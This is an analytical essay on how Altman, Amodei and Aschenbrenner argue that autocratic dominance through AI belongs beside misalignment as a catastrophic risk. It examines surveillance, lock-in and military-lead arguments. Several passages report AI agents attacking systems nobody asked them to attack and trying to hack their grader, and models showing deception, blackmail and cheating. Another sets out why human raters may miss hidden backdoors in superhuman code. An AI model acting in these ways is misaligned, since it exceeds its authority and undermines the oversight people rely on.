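# Authoritarian dominance through AI as a catastrophic risk in the essays of Western AI leaders

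## The essays, their authors and the terms they use

Authoritarian dominance through AI is the possibility that an autocratic state gets much stronger AI than anyone else has and uses it to make itself impossible to remove from power at home, to dominate other countries, or both. Three people from the American AI industry have argued that this danger belongs beside the better-known one that AI systems themselves slip out of human control. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. All three want democracies to lead in AI, and Amodei and Aschenbrenner have built a strategy around that lead.

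Their views moved as the technology did, so it helps to take the texts in order.

### The texts, 2023 to 2026

The first of the essays was OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. It sets out how the company meant to build "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most of the text is about releasing models gradually, testing them and sharing the benefits. Near the end, Altman writes that a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too. He doesn't propose a strategy for dealing with the autocratic regime. If anything, the passage leans against racing for such a lead, since he goes on to recommend that AGI developers coordinate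 to slow down at critical moments.

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner put online in June 2024, devotes much of a chapter to what Altman had put into half a sentence. The essay is 165 pages long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon anyone has ever built, thought China had a clear path to competing for it, and concluded that the United States must win.

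A month later Altman returned to the subject in the Washington Post, under the title "Who will control the future of AI?" He wrote that the world will get either AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, and that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) covers his proposals at greater length. He called for better protection against the theft of AI models, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and an international body to set norms, for which he gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model.

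Amodei's first essay in the series, "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), is mostly about AI's potential benefits, such as cures for diseases, economic growth in poor countries and peace. In it, he also defined "powerful AI" and proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the lead. He followed it in January 2025 with "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled markets with a capable model that it had trained cheaply. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Amodei argued that American limits on chip sales were working, and that only strict enforcement could keep China from getting millions of chips. Many people had taken DeepSeek's model as a sign that the limits had failed.

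Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, is the dark companion to "Machines of Loving Grace". It runs to 19,000 words, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, and sorts the risks of powerful AI into five categories: AI systems with hostile aims of their own, terrorists and others who want to cause destruction, dictators or rogue companies that use AI to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects.

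On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper, *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and the democracies are far ahead, perhaps by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has not, and Chinese laboratories have caught up with the American ones or even overtaken them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June and covers five areas of policy, from taxation to geopolitics. In it he asked for binding regulation, modeled on the agency that certifies airplanes. He also warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", and by then he had American institutions in mind as well as foreign ones.

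Those eight texts contain the argument, but Amodei has since written more. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the rate at which companies make their models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The last of the essay's three steps is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, reported that Amodei went further on 30 November, saying that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and asking Congress to impose a similar delay on every competitor.

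This is a real change of emphasis, though he has kept the premise about autocracies. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), quotes terms that the September essay still applies to China, including "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Altman has moved in a similar direction. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he talked with the White House that summer about having tools ready to pace AI development in case the government needs them. But The Next Web found that he still presented the contest as one of democracies against authoritarians.

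### What the authors stand to gain

Amodei and Altman sell the technology they write about, including to governments, and several of the policies they recommend would also benefit their companies. Limits on chip sales to China hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and so would the crackdown that the May paper calls for on "distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Altman's program would bring OpenAI more data centers, more power to run them, and foreign customers. The Next Web remarks that exporting American AI to friendly states is a fair description of OpenAI's market. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the valuation it was aiming for at about $1.4 trillion.

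Aschenbrenner never led a laboratory. At OpenAI he belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on how people might control AI much smarter than they are, and by the time his essay appeared he had founded an investment firm. Its fund, named Situational Awareness like the essay, bet on the companies that would supply the boom he had predicted, mainly memory-chip makers and data-center operators. It grew to a peak of more than $20 billion according to Hedgeweek, or $45 billion according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when those stocks fell and the banks that had lent it money asked for more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. In November 2026 the fund managed a little over $10 billion, most of it in private companies.

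Hedgeweek estimates that about $5 billion of that is a stake in Anthropic, so a large part of Aschenbrenner's fund now depends on how Amodei's company does. The two men also have close personal ties. Both once worked at OpenAI, and Roytburg's article is about Aschenbrenner's wedding to Amodei's chief of staff. None of this is improper, but it makes agreement among the three weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

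Some critics would discount nearly all of the argument on these grounds. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, treats Amodei's safety proposals as a route to "regulatory capture", in which established firms get rules so burdensome that smaller rivals can't meet them. That could be right, but the rules Amodei asked for in June would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which would not obviously benefit the company. It's hard to tell from the outside whether he is acting out of concern, self-interest or both.

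The other side has financial interests too. Jensen Huang, who argued in July 2026 that openly available models make America stronger, runs Nvidia, whose chips the export controls keep out of China. Almost everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, so that alone isn't enough reason to reject an argument.

An author's interest is better treated as a reason to check their claims. A drug company's trial of its own drug may be sound, but readers would still want to see the data. Outsiders can check some of the essays' claims, for example by estimating how many chips Huawei makes or documenting what the police do in Xinjiang, and for these it makes no difference who raised the subject. Other claims rest on the author's word. When Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he can feel the pace of progress from inside Anthropic, readers have to decide whether to trust him, and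 his position as a seller matters a good deal. His September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would, if it works as described, allow outsiders to check some of these claims too. Aschenbrenner presumably believes his forecast, since he puts billions behind it, but his investment isn't evidence that the forecast is correct.

### The basic terms

The authors don't all mean the same thing by very advanced AI. Amodei defines *powerful AI* fairly specifically. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including giving instructions to people and running laboratory equipment remotely, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a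 country of geniuses in a datacenter". All of this was hypothetical in 2024, but parts of it no longer are. The first item in his definition includes proving unsolved theorems, for example, and Axios reported that by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and neighboring fields.

*Superintelligence*, the word Altman and Aschenbrenner prefer, sets a higher standard. It means AI far more capable than humans at practically every intellectual task. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever describe it in *Governance of superintelligence* as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the smartest human. The difference between the two terms matters because a claim about what superintelligence could do to a rival's army may not hold for a system that only matches the best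 human experts, however many copies there are.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. This is why all three authors fear theft of the weights, and why *open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the file, come up so often in the dispute.

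*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. It can happen because engineers train a model instead of writing its behavior line by line. Amodei says training is more like growing something than building it. He lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviors already seen. The OpenAI agents that prompted his September essay also tried to hack the program that was grading them, though they did little damage. In the worst case, a much more capable system would do such things at a scale that nobody could stop. Amodei doesn't think theory alone shows that this is inevitable or even probable, but he considers it a real risk.

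*Compute* is the chips and computing capacity that companies need to train AI models and run them for users. Anthropic's paper calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Because a handful of companies make the chips, mostly in the United States and allied countries, governments can restrict these physical goods more easily than ideas. *Export controls* are legal limits on foreign sales of advanced chips, access to them, or the machines that make them. In a post on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei still puts keeping powerful chips out of authoritarian hands first in his summary of what to do.

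### Which autocracy they mean

An *autocracy* is a state where the people cannot remove their rulers through free elections and the courts, press and opposition cannot effectively restrain those rulers. The authors also use "authoritarian regime" and "dictatorship" to mean nearly the same thing. Dozens of states fit this definition, but the essays are nearly always about one of them, the People's Republic of China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

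The essays focus on China mainly because of its AI capability. Anthropic's paper describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier, and the CCP as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. That seems right, if incomplete. Altman's Washington Post article also mentions Russia, citing Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins in AI will rule the world, but the remark doesn't show that Russia has a comparable laboratory. North Korea is at least as repressive as China, but Aschenbrenner fears mainly that it might steal a superintelligence and use it to build biological weapons. China, by contrast, had a frontier-level model in July 2026, according to Axios. Anyone can download the weights of that model, Kimi K3.

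The other reason is the CCP's conduct. The paper cites censorship, the hacking of foreign companies and governments, and the security agencies' use of facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner adds the suppression of Hong Kong and the threat to Taiwan. He admits that he does not know what the CCP intends and that it might behave responsibly abroad even if it had superintelligence. He bases his argument on what it could do and what its record suggests. Anthropic's paper distinguishes the party from the Chinese people and says its concern applies to any powerful authoritarian system with frontier AI.

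Someone can accept all of this about the CCP and still not know how to respond. Amodei and Aschenbrenner recommend building, fast enough to stay ahead, a technology that they think might escape everyone's control. Does the danger of an autocracy with the best AI justify that strategy, or does it mostly make a dangerous race easier to defend?

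## What autocratic dominance means and how AI would bring it about

The essays are imprecise about what the danger of autocratic dominance is. Amodei and Aschenbrenner often use a single image, a dictator with the best AI in the world, to describe outcomes that would come about in different ways and hurt different people.

In *entrenchment*, a government uses AI to make its rule over its own people so secure that no revolt, defection by officials or reform could end it. In *subordination*, a government uses better AI to conquer other states or make them do what it wants. In a *divided world*, several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, but each has entrenched itself at home. Amodei compares this last outcome to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

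Amodei's "global totalitarian dictatorship" combines entrenchment and subordination, but either can happen without the other. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without conquering another country, while the Soviet Union controlled half of Europe for four decades before collapsing from within.

A government that wants to subordinate its rivals needs better AI than they have, but one that wants to control its own citizens only needs better AI than its citizens have. It could manage that even if its AI were years behind the leading country's, so a strategy of staying ahead of it wouldn't delay this control, although denying it chips might.

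### Repression without people to carry it out

A dictator needs police, soldiers, informers and clerks to arrest people on a large scale, and any of them may refuse. Amodei thinks this limits today's autocracies, because there is often a point past which people won't carry out orders. In August 1991, for instance, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent troops into Moscow to stop the country's reforms, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

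The limit is real but unreliable. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party replaced him, and the army went in anyway.

AI could remove even this unreliable limit. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police and soldiers under one political leader, who has programmed them to obey perfectly and so no longer needs to fear coups or popular uprisings. By June 2026 Amodei was applying the same idea to democracies, arguing that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to refuse.

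The regime would still need people to build the robots, maintain the data centers and hold the passwords, and its ruler would have to worry about engineers with secret access instead of generals with tanks. The AI would also have to be loyal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. But a regime that once needed the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people might need only a few hundred, or a handful, and a group that small is much easier to watch, pay and frighten than an army. Amodei describes his main fear as too few "fingers on the button".

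### The four tools

Amodei lists four ways in which AI could help a government seize power or keep it.

The most dramatic tool is *fully autonomous weapons*. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful onboard AI and all coordinated by an even stronger system. Such a force could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen, so it would serve both subordination and entrenchment. It also needs more physical resources than the other tools. Amodei noted in January 2026 that most weapons used in Ukraine were not fully autonomous.

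*Surveillance* needs much less. Amodei thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system in the world, read all the electronic communications it found there and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Secret police used to need people to go through the information they collected. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees to watch a country of 16 million. Language models can already transcribe, summarize and sort conversations in bulk, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on a future invention. The lists would contain mistakes, but a government willing to arrest innocent people could still use them.

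Amodei's evidence about *propaganda* is weaker. He points to "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed people's delusions, and to people who fall in love with AI companions. From these cases he infers that models that know a person for years could brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. But some people being very susceptible to a chatbot they chose to talk to doesn't show that most people would be susceptible to one their government pushed on them, especially if they already distrust the government. Past experience with propaganda isn't a great guide either, because nobody has lived for ten years with a persuasive assistant that secretly works for the state.

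The last tool is *strategic advice* from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". This AI adviser could plan diplomacy, military campaigns and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools. How much it would add depends on how often rulers fail because they lack good advice rather than because they ignore it.

The tools would reinforce one another. A ruler could use surveillance to find opponents, propaganda to keep their numbers small, and drones to suppress those who still resisted. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection, which would also let the ruler test the loyalty of the remaining officials.

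### What economists have measured in China

Most of this is conjecture, but there are data on one early form of AI-aided repression. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied the facial-recognition systems that Chinese police forces bought in the 2010s. They describe their article as the first direct evidence on the political consequences of AI.

The economists used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020. They combined these data with a government register of almost three million purchasing contracts, including some 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One city police department in Heilongjiang, for example, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

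They first find that unrest leads security agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area roughly the size of a large county or small province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to find out whether the technology then reduces unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more protest in places with more AI even if the AI reduced protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Local officials don't control the weather, and it affects how likely people are to protest, especially on days when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. They had an algorithm pick the combinations of 18 weather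 variables that best predicted unrest, then checked whether weather that favors protest had less effect in places whose police already owned a lot of AI.

It did. In their basic model, the effect of such weather on unrest is

0.92 − 0.23 × (the police's stock of AI),

where the stock is counted in standard deviations above or below the average. A prefecture with an average stock therefore gets an effect of 0.92, and one a standard deviation above average gets 0.69, which is a quarter less. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone did nothing detectable. Nor did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services had bought, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects modern, well-run local governments.

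The design is clever, but the result isn't overwhelming. Although the weather is close to random, the stock of AI isn't, so some other feature of the prefectures that bought a lot of it could still be affecting the result. The key estimate is also somewhat noisy. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the model and only at the looser 10% level in the other two. The unrest data also come from news reports about China, which censors its news. Beraja and colleagues reply that the censors mostly don't target local unrest, and that unrest counts from Radio Free Asia are similar.

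The finding about police jobs is the most relevant to Amodei's argument. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring significantly fewer people, and more of its new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is the direction he predicts, but it is still far from repression without people, because people at desks still had to decide what to do with the matches.

Beraja and colleagues also found a feedback effect. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. At least in this industry, repression helped pay for innovation.

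The study supports Amodei's claim that AI helps an autocracy control its population, and the technology it examined was much cruder than a "country of geniuses". But even with a large stock of police AI, most of the weather's effect on unrest remained. Beraja and colleagues explicitly don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The study measures local unrest, whereas regimes also fall to coups and splits among their leaders. Its main analysis also excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's security contracts. The study doesn't show that a regime with much better AI could become permanent.

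### How a lead becomes power over other countries

To subordinate its rivals, an autocracy would need what the essays treat as a *decisive lead*, an advantage in AI so large that those rivals could no longer defend themselves or catch up.

Aschenbrenner's model for this is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

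He then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much, because billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would give a country the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

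Amodei gives a rough idea of where the progress would come from. A country with 100 million AI "geniuses" could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, intelligence and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That's a far bigger claim than Aschenbrenner's. Medieval swordsmen and those Marines are at least four centuries apart, so each year of lead would have to equal well over a hundred years of ordinary progress. Amodei offers the comparison as an image rather than a calculation, but the two men are clearly not working from a shared estimate.

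Both also think a lead in AI could grow by itself. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, and a small gap may become too large for anyone to close. This has become more plausible since Aschenbrenner wrote, because AI now does much of the work of building its successors.

The weakest step in the argument is from faster research to military power. The coalition's 20-year lead in 1991 consisted of planes and bombs it had already built and crews who had trained with them. A country whose AI designs a better drone still has to get the materials, build the factories and test whether the drone works in bad weather. Aschenbrenner acknowledges these obstacles but expects robots to do the building as well, with economies growing by tens of percent a year. If he's wrong about the robots, a one-year lead in AI might give a country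 very little military advantage, except perhaps in hacking, where there's not much to build.

The Gulf War also shows that defeating a country's army doesn't give the winner control of the country. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another 12 years. When the United States occupied Iraq in 2003, it won the invasion in weeks and then fought insurgents for years. An autocracy with AI enforcers might avoid this trouble, since the tools it uses to repress its own population could also work on a conquered one. Keeping another country subordinate therefore probably depends on these tools as much as on better weapons.

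### Nuclear weapons and other defenses

One objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can't be conquered, however good the other side's drones are. Deterrence works because attacking a country makes no sense if it could still destroy its attacker after a surprise strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this threat of retaliation is much of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

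Amodei gives two reasons why nuclear deterrence might fail. First, an attacker could use AI to find nuclear submarines and sink them before they fire, manipulate the weapons' operators, or hack the satellites that detect launches. Second, a country might lose without ever reaching the point where it would use its nuclear weapons. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda may offer no clear moment to respond to, and a government might be unwilling to start a nuclear war even over an open drone attack. He isn't sure about any of this, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

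Aschenbrenner is much more confident. He expects superintelligence to let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces without suffering serious losses, by using better sensors, swarms of mouse-sized drones and improved missile defense. As an example of missile defense, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through, and they could destroy three cities. An attacker would need to do much better than that, against every submarine and mobile launcher at once and without a rehearsal.

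Specialists disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, interviewed two who think it probably couldn't. Winter-Levy works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani handled technology policy at the White House, according to 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit that published the interview. Both agree that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could gain an unrivaled ability to threaten and dominate the others. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could undermine it. Military planners have long considered strikes meant to wipe out an enemy's nuclear forces, and a successful one could start and finish a war in hours.

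Amodei's cautious version seems right, since nobody can promise that today's submarines will stay hidden from much better AI. That is a reason not to rely on deterrence alone, but it is far from showing that a lead in AI would defeat it. His point about bluffing is stronger because it doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough. During the Cold War, Europeans wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear-armed ally either, so an autocracy could subordinate a large part of the world without challenging any country's nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons also do not protect citizens from their own government, and in a divided world they might even help to keep each regime in place by ruling out rescue from abroad.

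A broader objection is that people will develop countermeasures, such as drones that shoot down drones, better cyberdefense and ways to make people resistant to propaganda. Amodei replies that these would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them, so the outcome would still depend on who has the best AI.

The word "comparably" leaves open how close a defender's AI must be to the attacker's. Defenders don't always need to match the attacker. Ukraine has held off a much larger army partly with cheap drones, and paper ballots are safe from even the most skilled hackers. If AI that is a year behind is good enough for defense, several countries could protect themselves and the lead would not be decisive. Amodei is right if defense requires nearly equal AI. Neither he nor his critics can know this yet, and the answer may well differ between drones and hacking. His reply is more convincing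 for citizens facing their own government, because the government controls the data centers and can take away their computers.

### Whether an autocracy would use its power abroad

All this concerns what an autocracy could do, not what it would choose to do. "Authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and a government can treat them terribly while leaving other countries alone. China hasn't fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* notes that many totalitarian regimes have been expansionist, but that there have been almost no open attempts to conquer large territories for about 50 years. It cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reminder that this could change.

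Aschenbrenner concedes that Beijing might show such restraint but thinks the record of similar dictators is too bad to rely on it. The recent decline in conquest isn't much reassurance either, because it came in a period when wars of conquest were expensive and often failed. Countries might not hold back if conquest became easy. A country with a decisive lead might not even have to fight, since a threat would be enough. Taiwan would have particular reason to worry, because Beijing already claims it.

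Still, this argument is about the temptations of overwhelming power, so it would apply to any state that had such power, including a democratic one. Showing that an autocracy is especially dangerous to other countries requires a further reason, such as the absence of courts, voters and a free press that could stop a ruler from starting a war. That reason is plausible, but it shows only that an autocracy is more likely to be dangerous. The step from "autocratic at home" to "would subordinate the world" is the least secure part of the case, though the claim about entrenchment doesn't depend on it.

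### Older work on permanent tyranny

People worried about permanent tyranny long before ChatGPT. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* appeared in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. It concerns governments like Stalin's and Mao's, which killed over 100 million civilians in the 20th century, mostly while trying to remake human nature. Little of the killing was necessary for them to stay in power.

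Previewing the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the best thing about these regimes is that they didn't last. Hitler's lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck, and based his answer on succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders are true believers. But as long as it competes with freer countries, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn tends to undermine their faith. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solves the problem of succession, and world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

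This fits Amodei's divided world rather well. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that Caplan's comparison with freer countries would also disappear if there were many governments, all of them totalitarian. AI might solve the succession problem directly, since a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police with instructions to carry on as before.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, or about half a percent per century if the risk is constant. On Econlib (2008), he described a "particularly scary" route to it, in which exaggerated fear of other disasters leads countries to unite under a world government that then turns totalitarian, but he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over that possibility.

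In *The Precipice* (2020), which 80,000 Hours quotes at length, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this outcome an "enforced dystopia". He treats Hitler and Stalin as proof that a regime can combine extreme control with imperial reach. He doubts that either had the means to make it last, but thinks AI could change that by monitoring everything people do in public and online. He also notes that encryption and the internet have helped rebels, so technology might favor them instead. His most useful contribution is to judge how bad such a regime would be by whether humanity could still recover and flourish after it ends. If so, Ord calls it a dark age. If the regime has destroyed almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, it's an existential catastrophe, even if it doesn't last for millions of years.

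*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI as capable as humans would make it technically feasible for a regime to last for millions of years. On its account, computers can first store a detailed description of someone's goals indefinitely, because error correction repairs any damage to the copies. Second, AI systems can pursue those goals without the drift that comes with each human generation. If a system's goals show signs of changing, its supervisors can restart it from the original version or have many copies vote. Third, an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power can watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from arising.

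The second step works only if people learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that this is possible, and say that if it isn't, the likely alternative is a world controlled by misaligned AI. The third step assumes dominance over the whole world, so the argument doesn't show that a single entrenched country with strong neighbors could last. They also say that they are discussing what is feasible, not what is likely, since perhaps hardly anyone would want to build an institution that even they couldn't later change.

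80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at below 1%. That's lower than one might expect from Amodei's tone, but the estimate concerns a regime that dominates much of the world and lasts for centuries or millennia. An autocracy could fall far short of that and still be impossible for anyone alive today to remove. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-term future by entrenching itself in one very powerful country, which doesn't require conquest.

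### A permanent autocracy that is peaceful and rich

A government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove counts as autocratic dominance even if it wants nothing from its neighbors and its citizens are rich, healthy and, as far as anyone can tell, content. Unremovable rule at home is enough. This leaves open whether such a case would be a catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner's reason for valuing democracy suggests that even a prosperous, contented autocracy might be a catastrophe. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts institutions that let people notice and correct mistakes. The citizens of this country have lost that ability. They can do nothing if the next ruler is cruel or if they change their minds about how they want to live. Their prosperity also depends on the ruler choosing to stay generous. Past rulers needed workers and soldiers, which gave them some reason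 to keep people fed, but a ruler with AI that does both jobs has no such reason. The citizens' contentment is hard to interpret, since the propaganda tool Amodei describes is meant to produce it.

By Ord's test, however, it probably isn't an existential catastrophe. If the country is China, about a sixth of humanity has permanently lost its political freedom, which is an enormous loss. But the other five-sixths aren't in danger and can still govern themselves and build a good future. It would be different if the regime ruled the whole world, or if every other country had gone the same way.

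Amodei might not accept this limit, because he tentatively suggests a stronger position, that powerful AI makes autocracy an unacceptable form of government anywhere. Even if he is right, a peaceful autocracy doesn't give other countries a self-defense reason to race against it. Their reason would have to be concern for the people who live there, and another country's lead in AI wouldn't by itself free those people.

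## Placing autocratic dominance beside misalignment

Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all put autocratic dominance in the same class of catastrophe as misalignment. The weakest reading of this is that both outcomes would be catastrophes. A stronger reading is that they would be comparably bad. The strongest is that it is acceptable to run some risk of one to avoid the other, which in practice means building AI faster than would otherwise be safe so that an autocracy doesn't build it first.

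Whether a risk is worth running depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it is, so the claim about running risks doesn't follow from the claim that the outcomes are comparably bad. People accept a tiny risk of dying under anesthesia to have a bad knee repaired, although death is far worse. Someone who thinks extinction much worse than any tyranny could still favor racing if they thought that AI was very unlikely to escape control and that an autocratic victory was very likely. A person who judged the odds the other way round could refuse to race even if they thought the two outcomes equally bad.

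### What each author claims

The earliest version of the pairing is a single sentence in the essay Altman wrote for OpenAI in 2023: "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world ..." Altman claims that both could cause grievous harm, but not that they would cause the same amount. Elsewhere in the essay he says OpenAI will operate as if the risks of AGI are existential, but he means its risks in general and doesn't single out autocracy.

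Altman therefore commits himself only to the claim that both are catastrophes. He doesn't endorse racing in that essay, where he recommends that developers slow down together at critical moments and points to a clause in OpenAI's charter about helping other organizations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of development. This is harder to reconcile with the choice he presented in 2024 between American-led and authoritarian AI, with "no third option", because there he assumes that somebody will control AI. If AI can escape control, there is a third option. More recently, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he told an audience in India that centralizing power risks ruin, a warning that applies to more than autocracies.

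Aschenbrenner gives each danger much more space. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he explains why he expects today's main method of controlling AI to stop working. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. But if a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, the person rating it can't tell whether the code contains a hidden way in for hackers, so training can't penalize it. The next chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", contains a section called "The authoritarian peril".

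Aschenbrenner seems to rank a third danger above the two that the layout suggests are equal. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a footnote, he says he is most worried about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unknown unknowns. He then adds that superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate "for billions of years". In the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says that the greatest existential risk from AGI is new means of mass death. The remark about billions of years is the closest he comes to arguing that tyranny could be as bad as extinction, and he doesn't develop it.

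Of these essayists, Aschenbrenner (2024) goes furthest toward accepting some danger of misalignment because of the danger from autocracies. At the end of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the "torch of liberty" won't survive if Xi Jinping gets AGI first, and concludes that America can't simply pause. He also expects armed forces to put AI into critical systems within a few years, because holding back would let their adversaries dominate them.

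But Aschenbrenner doesn't accept unlimited danger. He would spend six months of a lead on safety at a critical moment, and he thinks American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AGI, so he often sees no trade-off between safety and staying ahead. He does see one in a hypothetical case about the people running a future government AI project. Their safety measurements are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but then they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He asks what they should do and leaves the question open, though this is the case in which readers most need to know how much risk he would accept.

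In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doesn't rank misalignment against the seizure of power. He numbers five risks, with "autonomy risks", his name for misalignment, first and the seizure of power third, but the numbers aren't a ranking. When he says at the start of the chapter on seizing power that people should worry about it "likely substantially more so", he is comparing it with the previous chapter's subject, terrorists and other small groups, rather than with misalignment. The only list he orders by severity is of those who might seize power. It starts with the CCP, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies.

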